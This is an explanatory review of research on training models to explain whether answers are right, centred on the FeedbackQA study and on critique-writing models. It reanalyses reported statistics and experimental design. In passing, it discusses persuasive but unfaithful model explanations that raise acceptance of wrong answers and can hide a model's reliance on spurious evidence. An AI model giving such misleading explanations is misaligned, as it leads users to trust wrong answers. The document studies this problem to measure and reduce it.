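# Can a model learn to give useful explanations of its own answers from human judgements of correctness?

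## What makes an explanation of an answer useful?

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Retrieval systems score every passage in a collection, such as the web pages of a public health agency, against the question and return the passage with the highest score. Other systems, including today's chatbots, compose an answer word by word with a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Both kinds of system get some answers wrong, and the person asking often can't quickly tell which. An explanation alongside the answer could help. Researchers have been training models to write such explanations since about 2018, and one source of training data is people's feedback on answers they have just read.

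People can judge an answer by giving it a rating, which is a label without reasons, such as "correct" or "bad", or by writing a critique, which states what is right or wrong with the answer. Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*, collected both from crowdworkers who read a system's answers to questions about Covid-19. One worker rated an answer "could be improved" and added that the answer described some online risks but not how to protect against them. A developer could lower that answer's score using the rating alone. The critique also shows what is wrong with the answer, which a model would have to learn to do for its explanations to be useful.

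### Explaining the answer and explaining the model

Suppose a system answers a question about visa rules with a passage on airline hygiene. "This passage does not address the question" is an explanation of correctness. Such an explanation is text that gives reasons why an answer is right or wrong, regardless of who or what produced it. Anyone who has the question and the passage can check it. A faithful explanation is text that accurately reports what led the model to its answer. In this case, it might be that the passage and the question both contained "travellers", "arrival" and "border". A person who knows nothing about the system's internals can write the explanation of correctness but not the faithful one.

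Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that training a text generator on explanations written by people favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. Human judges cannot fix this, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. Users' ratings and critiques can therefore teach a model about the quality of answers, but not about its own inner workings. For this reason, most work on learning from such judgements trains models to explain the correctness of answers.

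Better decisions by users are no evidence that an explanation is faithful, because an entirely unfaithful explanation can also help its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose highlights are supposed to show the words behind its answer. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

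For a reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right, the need for a faithful explanation seems to depend largely on what the reader can check. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people treat a language model's explanations of its own output as arguments to weigh. A medical system, for instance, could set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The paper also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is in tension with that recommendation. A doctor with the patient's chart can test each argument, wherever it came from, but a patient without medical training cannot, and it would matter a good deal to that patient to know that the model had ignored the chart. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that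 persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations or on evidence that does not support the answer. Models' accounts of themselves still have some value, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help other models predict how the explaining model will behave, though researchers disagree about what tests of faithfulness measure.

### Counting decisions

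An explanation is useful to the extent that it makes the reader's verdicts more accurate. A verdict is the final judgement that an answer is right or wrong, or that one of two answers is better. Accepting an answer amounts to the verdict "right". This standard is more demanding than whether readers enjoy an explanation or feel more trust after reading it, because they may do both and still accept wrong answers.

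*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI systems. It distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour that experimenters can observe. Someone may distrust a system and still follow its advice. Overreliance is accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also treats overreliance as a behaviour, usually unintended, rather than a feeling.

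In an invented example, a system gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. A reader reads them under three conditions: with no explanations, with explanations that make every answer look good, and with explanations that give information about whether the answer is right.

| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 60 | 42 (70%) | 51 (85%) | 48 (80%) |
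| Wrong answers accepted, of 40 (overreliance) | 20 (50%) | 29 (72.5%) | 10 (25%) |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 62 | 62 | 78 |
| Discrimination, in percentage points | 20 | 12.5 | 55 |

A decision is correct if the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The reader makes 62 correct decisions without explanations (42 right answers accepted + 20 wrong answers rejected), 62 with persuasive explanations (51 + 11) and 78 with informative ones (48 + 30). Discrimination is the percentage of right answers the reader accepts minus the percentage of wrong answers the reader accepts. It is 20 points without explanations (70 − 50), 12.5 with persuasive ones (85 − 72.5) and 55 with informative ones (80 − 25). With persuasive explanations, the reader accepts nine more right answers and nine more wrong ones than without explanations, so the number of correct decisions stays the same but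 the reader is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

That the two totals of 62 agree is an accident of how many answers were right. Write $p$ for the share of right answers, $H$ for the rate at which the reader accepts right answers and $F$ for the rate at which the reader accepts wrong ones. The share of correct decisions is then

$$pH + (1-p)(1-F).$$

Moving from no explanation to the persuasive one raises $H$ by 0.15 and $F$ by 0.225, so the share of correct decisions changes by $0.15p - 0.225(1-p)$, which is zero when $p = 0.6$. If 80 of the 100 answers had been right, the same reader, behaving the same way, would have gone from 66 correct decisions to 73.5 on average, and the persuasive explanations would have looked like a success. With 40 right answers, the reader would have dropped from 58 to 50.5. Counting correct decisions therefore makes merely persuasive explanations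 look useful whenever the system is right often enough. This matters in practice because accuracy of the final decision is the most common measure in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It is reported in 16 of them, while overreliance is reported in 13.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call explanations "persuasive but not informative" if they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. To detect such explanations, they showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, so that accepting everything would score no better than chance, and they reported the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately. They also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with overreliance, the share of wrong answers that are accepted. In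 the invented example, false trust without explanations is 20 out of 62, or 32%, and overreliance is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

Overreliance alone is no better a target than accuracy, because a reader who rejects everything has no overreliance but makes only 40 correct decisions. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, address this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general leaning towards accepting or rejecting it. The usual formulas are $d' = z(H) - z(F)$ for the ability and $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$ for the leaning, where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve and a negative $c$ means a readiness to accept. For the invented reader, $d'$ is about 0.52 without explanations, 0.44 with persuasive ones and 1.52 with informative ones. The leaning goes from −0.26 without explanations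 to −0.82 with persuasive ones and −0.08 with informative ones. On this reading, the persuasive explanations barely changed the reader's ability and mostly made the reader more willing to accept answers.

Raees and Papangelis, drawing on earlier work on reliance, point out that a reader who already knows the answer will score well on discrimination without using the explanation, by accepting the system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments therefore ask people to commit to their own answer before they see the system's, and Berger and colleagues compute acceptance rates only from cases where the advice contradicted the person's own judgement. A control group that sees no explanations also partly corrects for what readers already know. The reader in the invented example scores 20 points without explanations, so only the other 35 can be attributed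 to the informative explanations.

### Two ways to train a model to explain

The simpler method is imitation. Developers show a language model inputs, such as a question and an answer, with explanations that people wrote for them. They adjust the model to assign a higher probability to each word of an explanation, given the input and the preceding words. After enough examples, the model produces similar text for new inputs. The procedure doesn't check whether that text is true of the new case, so a model can learn the tone and vocabulary of good explanations well before it can find the flaw in an answer.

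In reinforcement learning the model writes several attempts for the same input, and some procedure assigns each attempt a number, the reward. Training then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. In a common version, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, use, the push that attempt $i$ receives is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma},$$

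where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the pushes are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn the same, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing from that input. Reinforcement learning needs no model text to copy, but the outcome can only be as good as the reward.

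A program can compute the reward for an arithmetic answer by comparing the final number with the known solution. No such program exists for most questions people ask, so developers train a reward model to stand in for human judgement. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate answers and optimise it against the reward model's scores.

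Older reward models output only a number, while a generative reward model writes a critique of one or more answers and then gives a verdict. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that takes a question with two candidate answers, A and B, and writes a comparative critique followed by a choice of A or B. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, points out that generative reward models can also grade a single answer, for example with three points out of five, and suggest improvements. Their critiques are explanations of correctness in the sense above, though developers build these models to score answers in training, and no person has to read the critiques.

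Its own training usually involves reinforcement learning too, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the human preference label and 0 when it does not. The critique itself is not scored. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model called both factually correct and preferred A for its structure. The human critic also preferred A, but because B contained historical errors. The model's output would still get the usual reward of 1, since its verdict matched the human's.

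### What the early datasets left out

The first large collections of explanations for models to imitate predate generative reward models by several years. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) started from pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators saw the correct label and wrote down why it held. In one pair, the first sentence described a man or woman in black holding a stick, and the second said that this adult was walking away empty-handed. One annotator wrote: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) built a similar dataset, CoS-E, from multiple-choice questions. Its annotators saw the choices with the right one marked and explained why it was the most appropriate.

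In both datasets, people explained only correct answers. Some of their explanations come close to criticism. Annotators explaining a contradiction in e-SNLI gave the reason a sentence must be false, and some CoS-E annotators argued by eliminating the wrong choices. But no annotator was shown a system's wrong answer and asked to explain what was wrong with it. Li and colleagues list this as a gap in both datasets.

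A model that learns by imitating only justifications will write a justification even when its answer is wrong. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict a label and then explain it. In one test case, the network missed that the people in the scene were facing the camera, chose the wrong label, and gave an explanation that was sound apart from this omission. The network labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but only about 35% of its explanations for those 80 were correct by the researchers' own grading, which gave partial credit. A network that wrote its explanation before choosing the label reached 64%, though its label accuracy was about two points lower.

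Rajani and colleagues put the generated explanations to a different use, feeding them to a second model, whose accuracy on the commonsense questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. This helps a model choose an answer, but a person deciding whether to accept one needs text that criticises the answer when it is bad. To teach a model to write such text, someone has to show people a working system's answers, including the bad ones, and record their objections, as Li and colleagues did for their dataset, FeedbackQA.

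## What happened when a system was trained on its users' critiques?

Li and colleagues tested whether users' feedback on a working question-answering system could make the system more accurate and teach a model to explain why an answer is right or wrong. Training on the ratings raised accuracy by roughly two percentage points, but the critiques did not contribute to the gain. In a small test, readers who saw the model's explanations correctly judged 82% of answers, compared with 69% for readers who saw none. However, the readers who saw explanations may have copied the model's verdict rather than weighed its reasons.

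### Collecting the critiques

The answers came from public health websites during the Covid-19 pandemic. Li and colleagues collected pages from the World Health Organization (WHO) and from the governments of Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada (Quebec only). Some pages already listed frequently asked questions with their answers. For the rest, the researchers turned the text into passages and paid crowdworkers 20 cents for each question they wrote about a passage. This gave 2,951 passages and 27,722 questions, each paired with a passage that answers it. The researchers trained a separate retrieval system for each source on these pairs.

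The researchers then had crowdworkers judge the systems' answers. They gathered the questions in advance rather than letting workers ask their own, because a few people typing whatever came to mind would not have covered several hundred passages per source. Workers saw each question with the two passages that the system had scored highest. Three workers judged each question-answer pair, and each earned 40 cents for rating the answer "excellent", "good", "could be improved" or "bad" and writing a critique of its strengths and weaknesses. To qualify, workers had to rate a set of sample answers in line with the researchers' own ratings. The resulting dataset, FeedbackQA, has 9,434 feedback samples, and McGill NLP, the language research group at McGill University, has made it public. Li and colleagues deliberately collected no feedback on the Canadian passages, to see whether feedback on some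 sources would help with another.

The researchers sorted the contents of 100 critiques into four kinds. Nearly all the critiques contained a general review, such as a statement that the answer is irrelevant to the question. Critiques of good answers mostly went on to summarise the useful part. Critiques of bad answers tended to describe what was irrelevant or missing, and those of middling answers mixed all of these. One worker who rated an answer "bad" began with the general review that it did not answer the question, then described what was irrelevant (it was about visas for work in a critical sector) and what was missing (information on the pandemic visa in the question). Other critiques were much slighter, such as one that rated an answer "could be improved" because of its grammar and an unnecessary "yes".

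### A second model that rates and explains

The deployed retrieval system uses BERT, a language model that converts text into lists of numbers. The system compares the numbers for a question $Q$ with those for a passage $A_i$ to get a score $S(Q,A_i)$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_\theta(A_i \mid Q) = \frac{\exp S(Q,A_i)}{\sum_{A} \exp S(Q,A)}.$$

The sum is over every passage in the collection. Training raises the probability of the passage that answers the question. To save time, each training step compares that passage only with the passages that answer the other questions in the same batch.

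Li and colleagues used the feedback to train a second model, a reranker, rather than to retrain the retrieval system. The reranker rates the passages that the retrieval system picks out. Because the two are separate, developers can replace the retrieval system and keep the reranker. The reranker is based on BART, a language model with one part that processes a text and another that writes a new one. It takes a question and a passage as input, writes an explanation like the workers' critiques, and then predicts a rating from its internal state at the end of the explanation. The researchers also built a version that predicts the rating without writing an explanation.

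The three workers who judged an answer often chose different ratings, so the model learns to predict how their votes split. If $C_y$ workers chose the rating $y$, the target is

$$P(y \mid Q,A) = \frac{C_y}{\sum_{y'} C_{y'}},$$

and training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the target:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_y P(y \mid Q,A)\,\log\frac{P(y \mid Q,A)}{P_\phi(y \mid Q,A)}.$$

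Suppose two workers chose "excellent" and one chose "good", and the model gave these ratings probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, with 0.1 for each of the other two ratings. The loss is $\tfrac{2}{3}\log(0.667/0.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}\log(0.333/0.3)$, or about 0.23. It is zero only if the model gives "excellent" a probability of two thirds and "good" one third. A model that put all its probability on "excellent" would have a very high loss, even though most of the workers chose that rating.

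When someone asks a question, the retrieval system picks its five best passages and the reranker rates each of them. The final score of a passage is the sum of two probabilities:

$$\text{score}(A) = P_\theta(A \mid Q) + P_\phi(\text{excellent} \mid Q,A).$$

A passage with a retrieval probability of 0.5 and a 0.2 chance of "excellent" scores 0.7, so it ranks below one with a retrieval probability of 0.3 and a 0.6 chance of "excellent", which scores 0.9. Li and colleagues also tried the average predicted rating, counting "bad" as 0 and "excellent" as 3, but the probability of "excellent" worked better. The formula does not use the text of the explanation, which could affect the choice of passage only if writing it first led the model to a better rating.

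### The ratings improved the answers

Li and colleagues measured accuracy as the percentage of questions for which the right passage ranked first. They tested the reranker on the deployed system and on a stronger retrieval system built from BART, whose answers no worker had judged. Because adding any second model might help a little, whatever its training data, they also trained a control reranker on the original question-passage pairs, treating the right passage as an "excellent" answer and randomly drawn passages as "bad" ones. They trained another reranker on both kinds of data.

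| Accuracy on test questions, % | No reranker | Trained on feedback | Trained on original pairs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed system (BERT) | 64.75 | 66.59 | 65.98 | 67.97 |
| Stronger system (BART) | 67.42 | 69.12 | 68.33 | 70.10 |

The feedback reranker scored 0.6 points higher than the control on the deployed system and 0.8 points higher on the stronger one, although there was much less feedback than original data. Only the larger difference was statistically significant. The two kinds of data seem to complement each other, since the reranker trained on both did best in each row. This is probably because the workers judged passages that the system had chosen as good answers, rightly or wrongly, and these are harder cases than random passages. Labelling the system's top choices "bad" without asking anyone gave slightly worse results than using random passages, perhaps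 because some of those choices were fine. Feedback also helped on the Canadian questions, which had received none. With the stronger system, accuracy on them rose from 82.49% to 84.38%.

All of these results come from the version of the reranker that predicts ratings directly. Li and colleagues chose it because it did slightly better than the version that explains first on the validation set, a separate set of questions used to compare versions of a model. With the deployed system, the direct version scored 68.91% and the explaining version 68.68%. With the stronger system, they scored 70.70% and 69.86%. Both versions beat the retrieval systems alone, which scored 64.75% (deployed) and 68.73% (stronger). The researchers suspect that learning to explain and then rate is harder than learning only to rate, and that they had too little data for it. They may be right, and the differences are small,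 but the experiment gives no evidence that the critiques helped the system choose better answers.

The reported fall in accuracy on WHO questions, from 81.19% for the deployed system alone to 77.05% with the feedback reranker, is probably a clerical error. The paper's test figures for the deployed system alone, both the average and all five sources, match its validation figures for the same system to two decimal places. The 81.19% also doesn't fit the test set, where every other WHO result equals a whole number of right answers out of 549, as three runs over 183 questions would produce. The nearest possible scores are 81.06% (445 right answers) and 81.24% (446). However, 82 right answers out of 101 gives 81.19%, and 101 questions would account for every WHO figure on the validation set.

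If someone copied that row from one table to another, the paper omits the deployed system's real accuracy on the test questions, and the reported gain of 1.84 points compares results on two different sets of questions. On the validation set, where the comparison is sound, the feedback reranker raised overall accuracy by 4.2 points and accuracy on WHO questions from 81.19% to 85.15%, but the researchers had also used that set to pick the better version. The best estimate is probably the stronger system's gain of 1.7 points, since its test and validation figures differ, as expected. That system's accuracy on WHO questions rose slightly.

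### Readers did better with explanations

For the test with readers, Li and colleagues switched to the version of the model that writes explanations. They showed crowdworkers 60 question-answer pairs unseen in training, under four conditions: with no explanation, with a summary of the answer, with the model's explanation, or with a critique written by a person. The summaries came from another BART model, trained to summarise text. Each condition had its own workers, so nobody saw the same answer with two different texts. Two workers in each condition judged each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The researchers counted a judgement as accurate if it matched the original FeedbackQA rating, after converting "excellent" to "correct", "bad" to "incorrect" and the two ratings in between to "partially correct".

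In one published example, the question was "Can students work in aged care?" and the system returned a passage about precautions that Australian care homes should take against the virus. The model explained that the passage only covers precautions and leaves open whether students may work in such homes. This explanation is true, and it is useful because the passage is about the right place and people, so someone skimming it could easily take it for an answer. The summary said that care home residents should take extra precautions, which is also true but doesn't indicate that the question remains open.

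| Text shown with the answer | Accurate judgements, of 120 | Accuracy | Agreement between workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 69.17% | 0.31 |
| Summary | 89 | 74.17% | 0.30 |
| Model's explanation | 98 | 81.67% | 0.71 |
| Person's critique | 106 | 88.33% | 0.80 |

Agreement here is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two workers rank the answers in the same order and about 0 if their judgements are unrelated. The workers who saw summaries were a little more accurate than those who saw no extra text, but they agreed no better. Li and colleagues suggest that any extra text may make people think harder about an answer. The summary condition partly controls for this. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a work on explaining image classifiers, similarly uses uninformative explanations to separate the effect of paying more attention from the effect of the content. On that reasoning, the model's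 contribution is closer to the 7.5 points by which its explanations beat the summaries than to the 12.5 points by which they beat no extra text.

Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these percentages. If all the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between two conditions with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would be

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{120} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{120}}.$$

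By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the model's explanations improved on no explanation by between 2 and 23 points. Their advantage over summaries could be from −3 to 18 points, so the data are compatible with no advantage. The advantage of human critiques is more certain, at 9 to 29 points over no explanation and 4 to 24 over a summary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7.5 points between the summaries and the model's explanations, the researchers would have needed about 480 judgements per condition, four times as many as they had.

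The judgements were not independent, either. Two people who judge the same answer will tend to find it easy or hard together. If they were always right or wrong together, each condition would have only 60 independent judgements, and the interval for the difference between the model's explanations and no explanations would widen to between −3 and 28 points. However, every condition used the same 60 answers, so comparing conditions answer by answer could give a more precise estimate. Differences between workers are a bigger concern. Each condition had its own workers, and the paper does not report how many. If each had only a handful, one careful person could account for a good part of a 12-point gap.

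Small tests like this were common in language research at the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined human ratings of generated text in papers from a 2019 conference, and found that 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer. In its simulations, the most common design, with three workers per item and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale if workers and items varied as much as they usually do. Li and colleagues used fewer workers per item and fewer items. The comparison is rough because their readers chose labels that were marked right or wrong instead of rating text, but their test also needed more workers.

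González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) had already run a larger study of the same question, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*. They hired 75 workers for each of seven conditions and had each worker accept or reject 40 answers. They excluded each worker's first four decisions as practice, leaving about 2,700 decisions per condition. Their statistical analysis accounted for differences in worker ability and question difficulty.

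### Readers may have copied the verdict

The FeedbackQA test had a design flaw that making it much larger would not have fixed. An explanation that states or implies its verdict lets readers copy that verdict without weighing the reasons, a problem known as verdict leakage. Li and colleagues print three of the model's explanations, and all three leak the verdict. One, about whether to wear gloves in public, begins, "This answer is excellent because it unequivocally states that gloves are not recommended." "Excellent" is the rating that the researchers translated into "correct", so readers could choose a label from that word alone. The model learned to write this way from critiques that nearly always contained a general review of the answer.

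Some simple arithmetic shows how far copying could go. Suppose that the verdict in an explanation is right with probability $a$, and that readers copy it in a share $w$ of cases and otherwise judge as well as the readers who saw no explanation. Their accuracy would then be

$$wa + (1-w)\times 0.692.$$

If the model's verdicts were right 90% of the time, readers would need to copy only 60% of them to reach the observed 81.67%. If the verdicts in the human critiques were always right, copying 62% of them would produce the observed 88.33%. In both cases, readers could reach these figures without considering any of the reasons given. Copying would also explain why agreement between workers more than doubled, because two people who copy the same verdict agree with each other. Li and colleagues note that an explanation can raise agreement by misleading everyone in the same way.

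None of this proves that the readers copied. They had the passage in front of them and could easily check a remark such as "this covers precautions, not students". But two numbers that would help to settle the matter are missing. The first is $a$, how often the model's own ratings matched the workers', which the paper does not report. If the model was right about 82% of the time, its readers did no better than they would have by always following its ratings. The second is the accuracy of readers who see only the verdict, for instance "The system rates this answer as bad". The experiment did not include such a group.

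Earlier work gave reason to expect that seeing a program's verdict would by itself have a large effect. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with help from a program that was right 87% of the time. Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the program's decision, without revealing which verdict they supported, helped only slightly. Showing the verdict alone raised accuracy to 61.9%, and showing it with highlights raised accuracy to 72.5%.

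The extra ten points with highlights in the last of these figures may come from people following the program more often. Lai and Tan found that highlighting random words next to the verdict also made people follow the program more often. They followed it in 73.4% of cases with random highlights and in 78.7% with real ones. Because the program was usually right, following it more was bound to improve accuracy on average, whether or not people had understood anything. A study therefore needs both a group that sees only the verdict and enough wrong verdicts that blind copying clearly lowers accuracy.

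González and colleagues met both conditions fairly well. Half of their system's answers were wrong, and one group saw each answer with only the system's confidence, as a percentage adjusted to match how often the system was right. Readers can use this confidence figure as a verdict, though it is not quite one. It raised the accuracy of their decisions from 57.2% to 68.1%. The best explanation, a Wikipedia paragraph shown on screen with the confidence figure, raised accuracy to 77.6%. The confidence figure therefore accounted for about half of the total improvement, and the explanation for the rest. Li and colleagues cite this study but did not include a comparable group in their own.

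Those Wikipedia paragraphs gave readers facts they would not otherwise have had. FeedbackQA's explanations could not, because readers already had the whole passage. A fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), is closer to FeedbackQA. It showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, and let everyone open the documents behind each verdict. A control group read a sentence restating the verdict and the system's certainty. Other groups read explanations of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. People could use the verdict or ask for more research.

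| | Verdict restated | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Discrimination, in points | 37.3 | 36.6 | 39.3 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although people who saw explanations of the verdict rated them as more useful than the control group rated its restated verdicts. The result may not apply to the FeedbackQA model, which criticised another system's answers, because the system in that study explained why its own verdicts were right, even when they were wrong. The study still shows that an explanation can seem helpful without adding any measurable benefit over the verdict and the evidence alone.

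Explanations need not hide their verdicts, and a critique would normally show what its author thought of the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to guess the label from the explanation alone. They estimated that human explanations give the label away about 85% of the time in the commonsense dataset CoS-E and 97% of the time in e-SNLI. They point out that this does not make an explanation bad.

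Deleting the opening sentence would not solve the problem, because reasons can give away a conclusion without stating it. In a multiple-choice example from *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), the explanation that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers lets a reader pick "mexico" from the options without looking at the question. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes an extreme case in which a model could learn to write a full stop for every positive example and a comma for every negative one, which would let a reader choose the right label every time. It proposes letting people or models learn from explanations and then testing them without any. This suits research on whether explanations teach someone how a system behaves, but not research on how people decide whether to accept an answer, because they can see the explanation when they decide. Researchers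 have also developed metrics that correct for this leakage.

The most direct remedy for a test like Li and colleagues' is to add a group that sees only the verdict. The difference between that group's results and those of the group with full explanations would measure the value of the reasons. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies the same idea to earlier experiments, estimating how much explanations could add to what people achieve with the AI's prediction alone. In FeedbackQA, the verdicts could have come from the rating-only version of the reranker, which was not trained on critiques. The extra group would then also have shown whether collecting critiques, which take workers more effort, gave readers anything that ratings could not.

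### The original workers set the standard

A judgement counted as accurate if it matched the rating in the dataset, and the workers who gave those ratings also wrote the human critiques. The 88.33% therefore measures how well a critique conveys its writer's opinion of an answer. It would have been high even if the workers had been wrong, as long as they wrote clearly. Nobody with knowledge of public health checked the ratings for this test, but most of them concern whether a passage answers a question, which an attentive layperson can usually tell.

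Agreement among readers without explanations was low, at 0.31, which suggests that the labels themselves were hard to apply. The worker who rated an answer "could be improved" for its grammar also wrote that it did answer the question. The test converted that rating to "partially correct". A reader who cared only about content would reasonably choose "correct" and be marked wrong. Seeing a complaint about the grammar would lead the reader to choose "partially correct" instead, and accuracy would rise although the reader had learned nothing new about whether the answer was true or relevant. The model had learned from the same group of workers, so its explanations could also pass on their standards. The published figures do not separate the three labels, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from such cases.

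The three labels also make it impossible to calculate discrimination or overreliance. Readers never chose whether to accept an answer, although Li and colleagues describe them as doing so. The results give a reader's change from "partially correct" to "correct" the same weight as a change from "incorrect" to "correct", although the second fixes a far more serious mistake. The 12.5-point gain could come mostly from readers no longer labelling wrong answers "correct", or mostly from readers better distinguishing good answers from adequate ones.

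### A reviewer of another system's answers

The reranker wrote the explanations but had no part in choosing the answers. The retrieval system had already picked them by comparing lists of numbers, and the reranker had no access to that process. Its explanations are therefore about whether a passage is correct, not faithful accounts of why the retrieval system preferred it. In this experiment, then, one model learned to review another's answers rather than explain its own. This need not matter to a reader who wants to know whether to trust a passage, and it means one reviewer can serve several systems. But a developer who wants to know why the system keeps returning the wrong passages would learn only what is wrong with them. Li and colleagues did not test whether the explanations were at least faithful to the reranker's own rating, which it predicts after writing them.

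The critiques came from paid crowdworkers who had passed a test in rating answers and were responding to questions that others had written. Someone with a sick relative would read the same passage for different reasons, might notice different faults, and would probably not write three sentences about them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their setup only simulates a deployed system and that feedback from real users could be noisier or even malicious. The readers in the final test were also crowdworkers, paid 30 cents an answer. They had passed a similar test, and the researchers removed anyone who failed to spot randomly chosen answers planted among the real ones. This screening makes careless clicking a less likely cause of the readers' low accuracy when they saw no explanations, but it also means that they had practised the rating scheme by which the researchers judged them.

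## Do language models trained to write critiques help people find errors?

People find more errors in an answer when they can read critiques from a model trained to write them. It is much less certain whether they also get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the main experiments counted the flaws people found but not the good answers they wrongly rejected.

The FeedbackQA model learned from fewer than 10,000 critiques of short passages. In the same year, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked with much larger models at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked how people could supervise a model on tasks too hard for them to evaluate alone. They tried the simplest kind of help, having a model point out what is wrong.

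### One model that answers and criticises

The task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, the question was about the setting of a story narrated by a follower of a silent king. The king turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

The researchers trained a single model on five connected tasks.

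| Task | Training examples (summaries) |
|---|---|
| Answer the question | 6,235 |
| Say whether an answer has a flaw | 31,279 |
| Write a critique of a flawed answer | 15,277 |
| Say whether a critique is valid and helpful | 41,724 |
| Rewrite an answer to fix its flaws | 14,323 |

The researchers collected these examples in three rounds and did all the training by imitation. First, paid labellers wrote questions about passages and answered them, and the researchers trained a model on the results. Next, labellers read that model's answers, rated each from 1 to 7, wrote a separate critique for each flaw and often rewrote the answer to fix it. The researchers also took the yes-or-no labels from this round, counting an answer as flawed if the labeller had written any critique of it. In the last round, a newly trained model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer, and labellers marked the helpful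 ones.

The researchers deliberately used one model for every task. They reasoned that the critic could then recognise any mistake that the answering model had learned enough to recognise.

The critic learned only to explain what is wrong with an answer, whereas the early datasets e-SNLI and CoS-E contained only justifications of right answers. When asked for a critique, the model produces one even if the answer is perfect, so the researchers used its separate yes-or-no judgement to decide whether a critique was needed.

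### Labellers found more flaws with help

In the main experiment, labellers wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary. Half also saw up to eight critiques from the most capable model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. The summaries came from three sources: the same model, a person doing the task honestly, and a person who had hidden a serious flaw. Six labellers worked on each question, one for each combination of summary source and access to critiques.

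Labellers who had help from model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the critiques they submitted came from the model, and they edited only 15% of the ones they adopted. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries that drew any critique | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
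| Hidden flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The misleading summaries give the best evidence, because their writers knew what was wrong with them and could check whether labellers had found it. On the other summaries, a labeller who accepts a spurious objection looks the same as one who notices a real fault. Each detection rate has a standard error of about 5 points. If the two rates are independent, the 18-point improvement has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points, so the critiques probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

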